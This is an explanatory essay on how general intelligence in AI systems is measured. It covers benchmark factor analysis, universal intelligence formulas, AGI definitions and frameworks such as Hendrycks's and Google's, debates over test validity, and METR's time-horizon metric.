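A correlation between tasks can come from anything that improves performance on all of them. Kearns thinks the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size.

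That is a real drop, but three quarters of the correlation remains. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor splits into three main factors in a statistical model that includes size and assumes a logistic relation between ability and scores. But the logistic model produced almost the same three factors without information about size, so the logistic assumption, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have caused the split.

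Kearns's prediction test is better evidence against the size explanation. Kearns left out each task in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to fit how it related to those abilities, and tried to predict the top 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's preferred model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both predicted better than size on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks evidently contain information about a model that its size does not. Some of that information may be about training data, since a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a larger one.

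Release date also makes scores rise together, because newer models are better at most things. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation among the five benchmarks was then 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which matches the formula for equal correlations. So even among models of the same date, those that did better on one test tended to do better on the others.

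It is harder to rule out that scores rise together because developers work on each ability separately. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers with enough money work on all of them.

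Benchmark scores would look much the same whether tasks draw on a shared underlying ability or developers improve many separate skills at once. Epoch cites some mild evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need to do if every improvement carried over to everything else. But models trained to predict the next word in ordinary web text did once beat specialised models at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for, as we would expect if the tasks draw on a shared ability.

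The difference hardly matters to somebody choosing a model for ordinary office work, because developers have probably trained for that work in either case, but it matters a great deal for judging progress towards AGI. In the contingent world, a high index shows that a model is good at the kinds of task its developers worked on, but is little guide to its ability at other kinds. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Robot control looked like a good candidate until Playground began to suspect that AI companies were training for that too.

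### A factor between models says nothing about how one model works

The general factor describes differences between models, while cognitive synergy is a claim about how the parts of a single system depend on one another, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Imagine three companies that each sell a "big-switch" machine containing ten unrelated programs. The first company spends $1 million on each program, the second $10 million and the third $100 million. The more expensive machines do better on all ten tasks, so the scores correlate almost perfectly and one factor accounts for nearly all the variance. Yet no program uses another, so deleting one would leave the other nine working exactly as before.

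If three integrated systems, each with ten components that all depend on one another, were built with the same three budgets, their scores would also rise together. The analyst would find the same general factor in both cases, and so would learn nothing from it about synergy.

Other statistical models come closer to the synergy idea. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe cognitive diagnostic models, in which a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. In one version a question requires all of its skills, like the ten-component task in which every part must work, while in another any one skill is enough. Both versions allow for slips and lucky guesses. An evaluator could fit both to AI systems' test results to see which fits better, but someone would first have to list the skills that each question needs.

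Jo and Wilson argue more broadly that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what capability is, and that most benchmark reports leave that theory unstated. An item response model can give different ability estimates to two AI models with the same percentage of correct answers if they missed different questions. Jo and Wilson also argue that these methods assume random errors, which is reasonable for people but often wrong for AI systems. A change of wording or format can shift a model's answers systematically. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove such an error if all the questions have the same format.

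### Which models and tests go in

The size of the general factor also depends on which systems are included. If four language models scored 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a chess test and 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a law exam, the correlation between the two tests would be 1. Adding a chess engine that scored 100 at chess and 0 at law would lower it to about −0.45.

Goertzel was thinking of chess engines, while recent analysts compare language models, so the strong general factor they find applies to language models and not to AI systems of every kind. The same limitation applies to the ECI, for which Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A low score can therefore mean that a system is weak or that it is narrow.

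The range of model release dates affects the correlations for the same reason. Epoch AI's data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch points out that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark in the collection covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other tests may well be lower.

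A narrow range of dates can also make the general factor seem to disappear. The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to results on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models, so the first component would have at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added the new models to all the earlier ones, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. Many recent models also score close to the maximum on these old benchmarks, so the small differences between them are largely noise, which by itself weakens correlations.

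The choice of tests has a similar influence. Ho and colleagues admit that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that, because they fit whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. Developers also choose which results to publish, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

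### Where models with the same overall score differ

In Epoch's 2025 analysis, a second component was just large enough to stand out from chance. Its weights were positive for benchmarks on which models use computers or carry out office tasks, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The author couldn't name it until a colleague looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were both among the five lowest, although they are very far apart in general ability, so the second component has little to do with how good a model is overall.

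Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well in other areas. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the earlier pattern, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. It was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

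Krakauer looked for the same kind of unevenness by removing the general factor and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but most of the negative correlation comes from the method itself. Removing a factor on which five tests have nearly equal weight is like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders add up to about zero, so a high one must be offset by low ones, and the average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic problems with writing short programs at 0.53.

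Raw percentages are a poor guide to a model's strengths. Astra scored higher on FrontierMath's hardest tier than on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which might mean that it is better at mathematics than at working in a terminal, or only that Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder. The index can help separate these explanations because it takes into account how other models scored on the same tests.

But this comparison is always with other language models, so a weakness they all share never appears in any model's profile. If Epoch added a benchmark of tasks like loading a washing machine, which every model failed in Artificial Analysis' test, the fit would assign it a very high difficulty and leave the models' capability scores almost unchanged. Most adults can do such tasks but would fail GPQA Diamond, so their scores would not fit the same scale. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is higher than that of any other model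 Epoch had rated by then, but nobody can convert it into a distance from human-level intelligence.

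## Can many task scores be combined into one measure of the whole?

Statistical indices such as Epoch's use existing benchmark scores to estimate what the models have in common. Some researchers instead start from a theory of what intelligence consists of, and use it to choose and weight the tasks.

In the discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post, Russell Wallace called for a compound test, arguing that even a perfect score on one test doesn't show how many others a system would fail. Another participant, Tim Tyler, suggested having a machine generate the tests, as the AI researcher Shane Legg had already tried, and said that the problem of testing intelligence was solved. Goertzel replied "Absolutely not", saying that people know how to test certain kinds of human intelligence, but that those tests don't suit machines with very different designs. He also had his objection about the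 weights.

### Weighing every possible task

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed weights that come from mathematics instead of personal judgement. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person.
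- μ is an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, and a game of guessing coin tosses is another.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which this total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", a simple model of a computer.
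- Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight of each task. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

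Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should continue with 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. A test that gives simple environments more weight will, on average, give higher scores to agents that reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair, because a rule can be good for choosing between explanations without showing which environments matter most.

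Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each of infinitely many environments. To confirm that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, which practical tests could approximate by generating random programs and using them as environments. Legg and Veness built a prototype of such a test and used it to compare several learning programs (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011).

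The weights largely decide which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. The learner usually repeats whatever has worked best and otherwise acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns anywhere else. The simple learner therefore has more universal intelligence. That ranking makes sense for a measure of generality, but the same weights also produce odd results. An advantage of 0.01 in a 10-bit environment adds about ten times as much to the score as going from total failure to a perfect result in a 20-bit one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the others determines nearly the whole score.

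The weights also depend on the reference machine, so choosing a machine means choosing the weights. On a computer with the rules of chess built in as a single instruction, a program for chess might need only a few bits. Chess would then account for much of the total, and Deep Blue could overtake the simple learner. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Hutter later became more pessimistic. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine.

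### The roadmap of 2012

Even if we agreed on a formula for general intelligence, we still wouldn't know what counts as human-level. Adams and colleagues made this point in their roadmap, noting that human intelligence is broad but suited to the kinds of environment people grow up in. The three test batteries below therefore start from what people can do.

The roadmap came out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. Adams and colleagues thought human intelligence was so varied that developing a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI was "practically impossible". They instead proposed seven scenarios, each combining an environment with tasks to do there. In one, a system learns video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In others, it attends a preschool as a robot or a virtual child, works through the school reading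 curriculum, or joins a real high-school class through a screen. The coffee test is another of the scenarios.

To make sure the tasks in each scenario were varied enough, Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competency, including memory, planning, social interaction, emotion and the ability to model oneself and others. One preschool task tests the last of these. Ben puts a ball in a red box and, while Sam is out of the room, moves it to a blue one. The system must say where Sam thinks the ball is.

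Although they had given up on precise measurement, they suggested how to read the results. A system that did well in several scenarios on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas would represent "interesting AGI progress". At 50%, its developers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they had almost reached AGI.

Goertzel co-wrote the roadmap, but these percentages are hard to reconcile with his 2011 post. If a system with six or seven of its ten components can hardly do anything, it will cover almost none of the competency areas until it is nearly complete, and then cover most of them at once. Its developers might never see a result of 50%. A competency is something a system can do, while a component is a part that helps it do that, and a system could need 95% of its components to show half of the competencies. The roadmap's percentages may still be useful, but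 they don't measure how much of the work is done.

The roadmap also warns of the "big switch statement", which Hernández-Orallo calls the "big-switch" machine. To guard against it, Adams and colleagues recommended drawing the environment from a broad class, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of one that developers had seen in advance. They also argued that, because many of their competencies involve learning, even a big switch would have to choose among programs that could learn a great deal themselves.

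The first defence is the better one. ARC-AGI-3 now uses it in something like the video-game scenario, though its games are much simpler than *Tomb Raider* and *Half-Life*, which the roadmap mentions. GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 would count as success in part of one of the seven scenarios.

### A percentage for AGI

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to state the distance to AGI as a single number. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of mental tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16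 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and forms its own list of ten from the rest.

Each ability is worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
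| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
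| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its profile of a frontier model from these figures. Newer models would surely score higher, at least on reasoning. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought lasting memory would need one breakthrough. Khoja, who had worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

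The profile of scores is more informative than the total. A third of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't take in pictures or sound. That is a real gain in breadth, but it differs in kind from the seven points for reasoning, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

The list of abilities also affects the total. One of the 16 human abilities covers both storing and retrieving long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, as newer versions of the theory do, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the score. If they had kept it as one ability and averaged GPT-5's results for the two halves, the model's total would have been 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with relying on an established theory, but notes that the definition's proponents still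 had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine the scores.

The scores also depend partly on the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available and developers can't simply train on the answers. This also makes the definition last longer. But they accept that different graders may reach different totals, so scores from different graders may not be comparable.

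### Google's ten faculties

Google's framework of March 2026 also has ten parts, but doesn't add them up. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several faculties at once. If a system did well on the basic faculties but badly on the composites, that would suggest its faculties were not working well together. The roadmap and the Hendrycks definition both include tasks that combine abilities, but neither puts those tasks in a separate category.

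To evaluate a system, testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, in different formats, using unpublished questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

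The human sample is the protocol's best feature because it shows how a system compares with people on each faculty, which a score like "7% out of 10%" does not. But beating the median person on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it seems. Google describes a system that does this as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. About one person in a thousand would be if the scores were unrelated, and about one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better all-round profile than most adults.

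When Google published the framework, many of the tests didn't exist. Google announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties, out of ten, where it thought the gap in testing was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The paper illustrates its profiles with three invented systems.

Google and Hendrycks also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover up a weakness, such as feeding a model a very long record of past work because it can't form lasting memories, or letting it search the web because it misremembers facts. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. Google would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. It admits that a model's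 measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A model with a good external memory could score zero for long-term storage on Hendrycks's tests and do well on Google's. Google's approach is clearly better for judging what a product can do, but the Hendrycks approach is more useful to researchers who want to know what the model itself still lacks.

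### What an average assumes

Suppose one system scores 60 on all ten abilities, and another scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both average 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 60 for the first system and 0 for the second.

Choosing between these two means implies a position on cognitive synergy. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the product of their scores, so it suits tasks that need all ten components. The ordinary mean suits a system whose strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A tester can't tell which mean is more suitable from ten separate scores, and would have to set tasks that need several abilities together and see which mean predicts the results better.

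Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single mean. A whole family of means has the form

M = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s stands for the ability scores and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results as the final score. The first two rows of the table give Fourati's results, and the other two apply the same method to the invented systems above.

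| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 60 on all ten abilities | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 on six, 0 on four | 60 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The method clearly separates the two invented systems and cuts GPT-5's score by more than half. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

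But the new score also depends on two choices. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, to represent the smallest competence that a test could detect. Using one point out of 100 instead would have given about 39. The range of p matters just as much. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would have raised GPT-5's score from 24 to about 46. Fourati prefers a moderate range and excludes values below −1 because they make the score depend almost entirely on the weakest ability, but the data don't require that cutoff.

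Fourati supports the lower scores by pointing out that they resemble results on hard benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's lower score of 24% than to its higher score of 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a difficult set of reasoning problems, close to its lower score of 7%. This is very weak evidence, because a percentage on one scale has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Systems have since scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test that doesn't require lasting memory.

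The more serious assumption is that general intelligence requires all ten abilities. Fourati describes a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 instead of 0 for memory storage. Its ordinary mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 instead of 16. Whether the improvement deserves so much credit depends on what the system has to do. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. His other abilities still let him hold a conversation and score above average on an intelligence test, but they could not make up for the loss enough for him to live alone, and he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

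Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. This is better than replacing one total with another, because readers can see the zero and judge whether it matters for the work in question.

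### Does a test of reasoning measure reasoning?

Combining scores can't help if the tests don't measure the abilities they are named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts review them using a standard set of questions.

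Of the papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases, the definition described a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% used only material that was easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

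One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore won't predict how it performs on the same mathematics with larger numbers, where language models have often done poorly. Easy numbers suit the exam's original purpose, but they limit the benchmark in a way that has nothing to do with mathematical reasoning.

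The review is limited too, because two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately often, and a benchmark may be a good test even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. But the three batteries need tests for dozens of abilities, and much of the available material comes from benchmarks like those reviewed.

Changing the questions is a more direct check. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, compares AI systems with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Mitchell checked for a similar problem using letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, "abcd" becomes "abce", and the solver must work out what "ijkl" becomes. Earlier research had found that language models did as well as people on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell wrote versions with a scrambled alphabet, which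 the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People still did well, but the scores of three GPT models fell sharply. The models' scores on the original puzzles had therefore overstated how general their ability was.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had done the earlier research, disagreed. They found that GPT-4 could solve the scrambled puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code, and suggested that the models had had trouble counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, rather than seeing the analogy. Changing a question can add a new difficulty, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. These models are now old, and their results are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same puzzles, but they are still a good reason to test each ability in more than one form.

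A test can also understate an ability. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic also made models do much worse. In both cases the low scores seem to come from weak vision. The same weakness could therefore lower a model's scores for both reasoning and visual processing, and an average would count it twice.

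Mitchell advises researchers to look closely at "the 12% of items that your model got wrong", because the types of error give some of the best clues to how a system works. This advice fits Newell's complaint that people can reach the same score by different methods. Google, by contrast, deliberately judges systems only by what they can accomplish, so that its framework can compare systems of any design. It relies on varied and unpublished tasks to catch systems that succeed by shortcuts.

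A reader of Mitchell's post raised a more basic objection to giving machines tests designed for people. A person's score on an adult intelligence test is meaningful because it predicts how they will do in education, work and daily life. A language model's score at the 99th percentile has not been shown to predict anything similar. The objection is right about the percentile, but researchers can establish what a score predicts for machines as psychologists did for people, by checking it against other results. The general factor among language models is a start, though so far it mostly predicts scores on other benchmarks.

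### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions that evaluators tend to conflate. Generality is the aim of building systems that perform well on many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. Realism is the belief that a single underlying property explains a system's performance. They keep generality and drop the other two, arguing that intelligence has no settled definition and that tests of it predict practical performance poorly. For example, the models that did best on ARC-AGI were not always the ones users preferred in a large public comparison.

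They define a model's generality as its expected score on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which again has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's formula. To show that this definition is enough, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot for ball games. The first aims for good performance across handball, badminton and polo. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the tasks that matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and can't find one that fits them. The first engineer wins, but only because polo was among that engineer's tasks from the start. The example gives no reason to expect the first robot to do better than the others at water polo.

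Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty and plotting how often a model succeeds at each level. They count a model as general if it solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it, and as specialised if its successes are scattered. Their measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread of the successes along the difficulty scale.

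This measure reflects something that averages leave out, but it can't serve as a measure of progress. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The second model can do much more, but because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty, the formula gives it only about a thirtieth of the first model's generality. The measure makes sense only alongside a separate figure for the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve.

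An evaluator who gives up the word "intelligence" and claims only that a model succeeds on 80% of a certain range of tasks doesn't have to prove that any of them measures reasoning or memory. But the score no longer explains why the model fails on the other 20%, and explaining such failures is the main use of an ability profile. The evaluator also still has to specify Q. Dhar and colleagues want it to reflect the tasks people really use these systems for, and to change as those uses change. For a system that is supposed to do what people do, the obvious place to look for such tasks is in people's work.

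## Do tests of long, varied work measure the whole system?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, suggested that researchers judge their systems by an "employment test", which measures progress as the fraction of people's jobs that machines can do acceptably. Adams and colleagues adopted the same goal for their roadmap.

Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. But a large enough "big-switch" machine, which selects a separate program for each job, could do those tasks without human-level AI. Nilsson argued instead for a single system that starts with few abilities and can learn any job, much as a new employee does. So the fraction of jobs done is evidence about a whole system only if one system does them all and nobody rebuilds it between jobs.

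Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test makes specialisation difficult in another way. It has only one task, but the robot's makers can't tell it in advance where the coffee is or how the machine works. A robot that was bad at searching, recognising objects or coping with a missing filter could fail. But a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it made coffee nearly everywhere, and that robot might still be unable to fold a shirt. A pass would show only that several abilities work together when the robot makes coffee.

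### Three difficulties from 2009

Researchers who built integrated systems already knew that such tests would be hard to interpret. Langley and Messina reviewed the reasons in *Experimental Studies of Integrated Cognitive Systems* (2004), and a workshop at the University of Michigan discussed the problem in October 2008. Laird, Wray and colleagues published the workshop's conclusions in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009). They wanted competence as broad as the chess teacher's, but did not expect a system with that breadth to achieve the best possible performance on any one task.

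They pointed out that it is often hard to tell which part of an integrated system caused a behaviour. If a robot brings the wrong cup, it may have misheard the request, forgotten it or failed to recognise the cup. Their remedy was to change one component at a time and measure the effect on the behaviour.

A system's design is also hard to separate from the knowledge its builders put into it. Good behaviour may reflect "clever engineering of the content" more than anything general about the system. A programme sponsored by the US Air Force compared four architectures on a few tasks in one domain, and one of its lessons was how hard it is to control for this knowledge.

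Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have read about almost everything a tester might set. Epoch AI tried to get around this by using the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures don't show how much prior knowledge helped. But Astra's success with the sequel can't have come only from what people had written about the old game.

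The last difficulty is that a human-level system should keep learning for months, so its behaviour depends more and more on its own history. Testers can't repeat a six-month task hundreds of times with small variations, as they can a one-minute task. Epoch has a small version of such a test, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. In July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence that they learned from experience. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games, though ten games of one board game are still far less than months of varied work.

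### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, a task that takes a specialist about eight hours. METR calculates a model's time horizon in four steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to very long.
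2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

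where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. This is the same kind of curve that Epoch fits for its capability index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from other models' scores. The result is therefore in hours of human work, a unit that means something outside the set of models tested.

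A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in much less time. The figure applies only to the kinds of task in METR's collection, so it doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in 27 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about one hour. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

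The full title of their article adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One cause is the length of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can't clearly identify the task length at which it would succeed half the time. At the November rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours within a year. Timing one person on one task of that length would take almost seven working weeks, and METR would need many such tasks and some longer ones.

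New tasks can also change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised the collection in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster one, so the choice of tasks has a large effect on any forecast.

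The other cause is that much valuable work has no answer that a program can check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Software tasks that are very easy to check are at the other extreme. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in March 2026 that public models already had a horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. It also points out that a large team could finish many such projects even if each member worked only a few hours and knew little about the whole. If so, a task that takes one person a year may just be a very long series of small tasks. It would then test persistence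 and coordination but give little evidence about the kind of integration Langley and Goertzel had in mind.

### What the 50% mark hides

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at other levels of reliability. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

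chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

In this model the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 97.5% chance of getting through any given hour, and 0.975 to the 27th power is about 0.5. This is the same calculation as the ten-component one, with hours in place of components. Raising that hourly chance from 97.5% to 98.7% would double the horizon.

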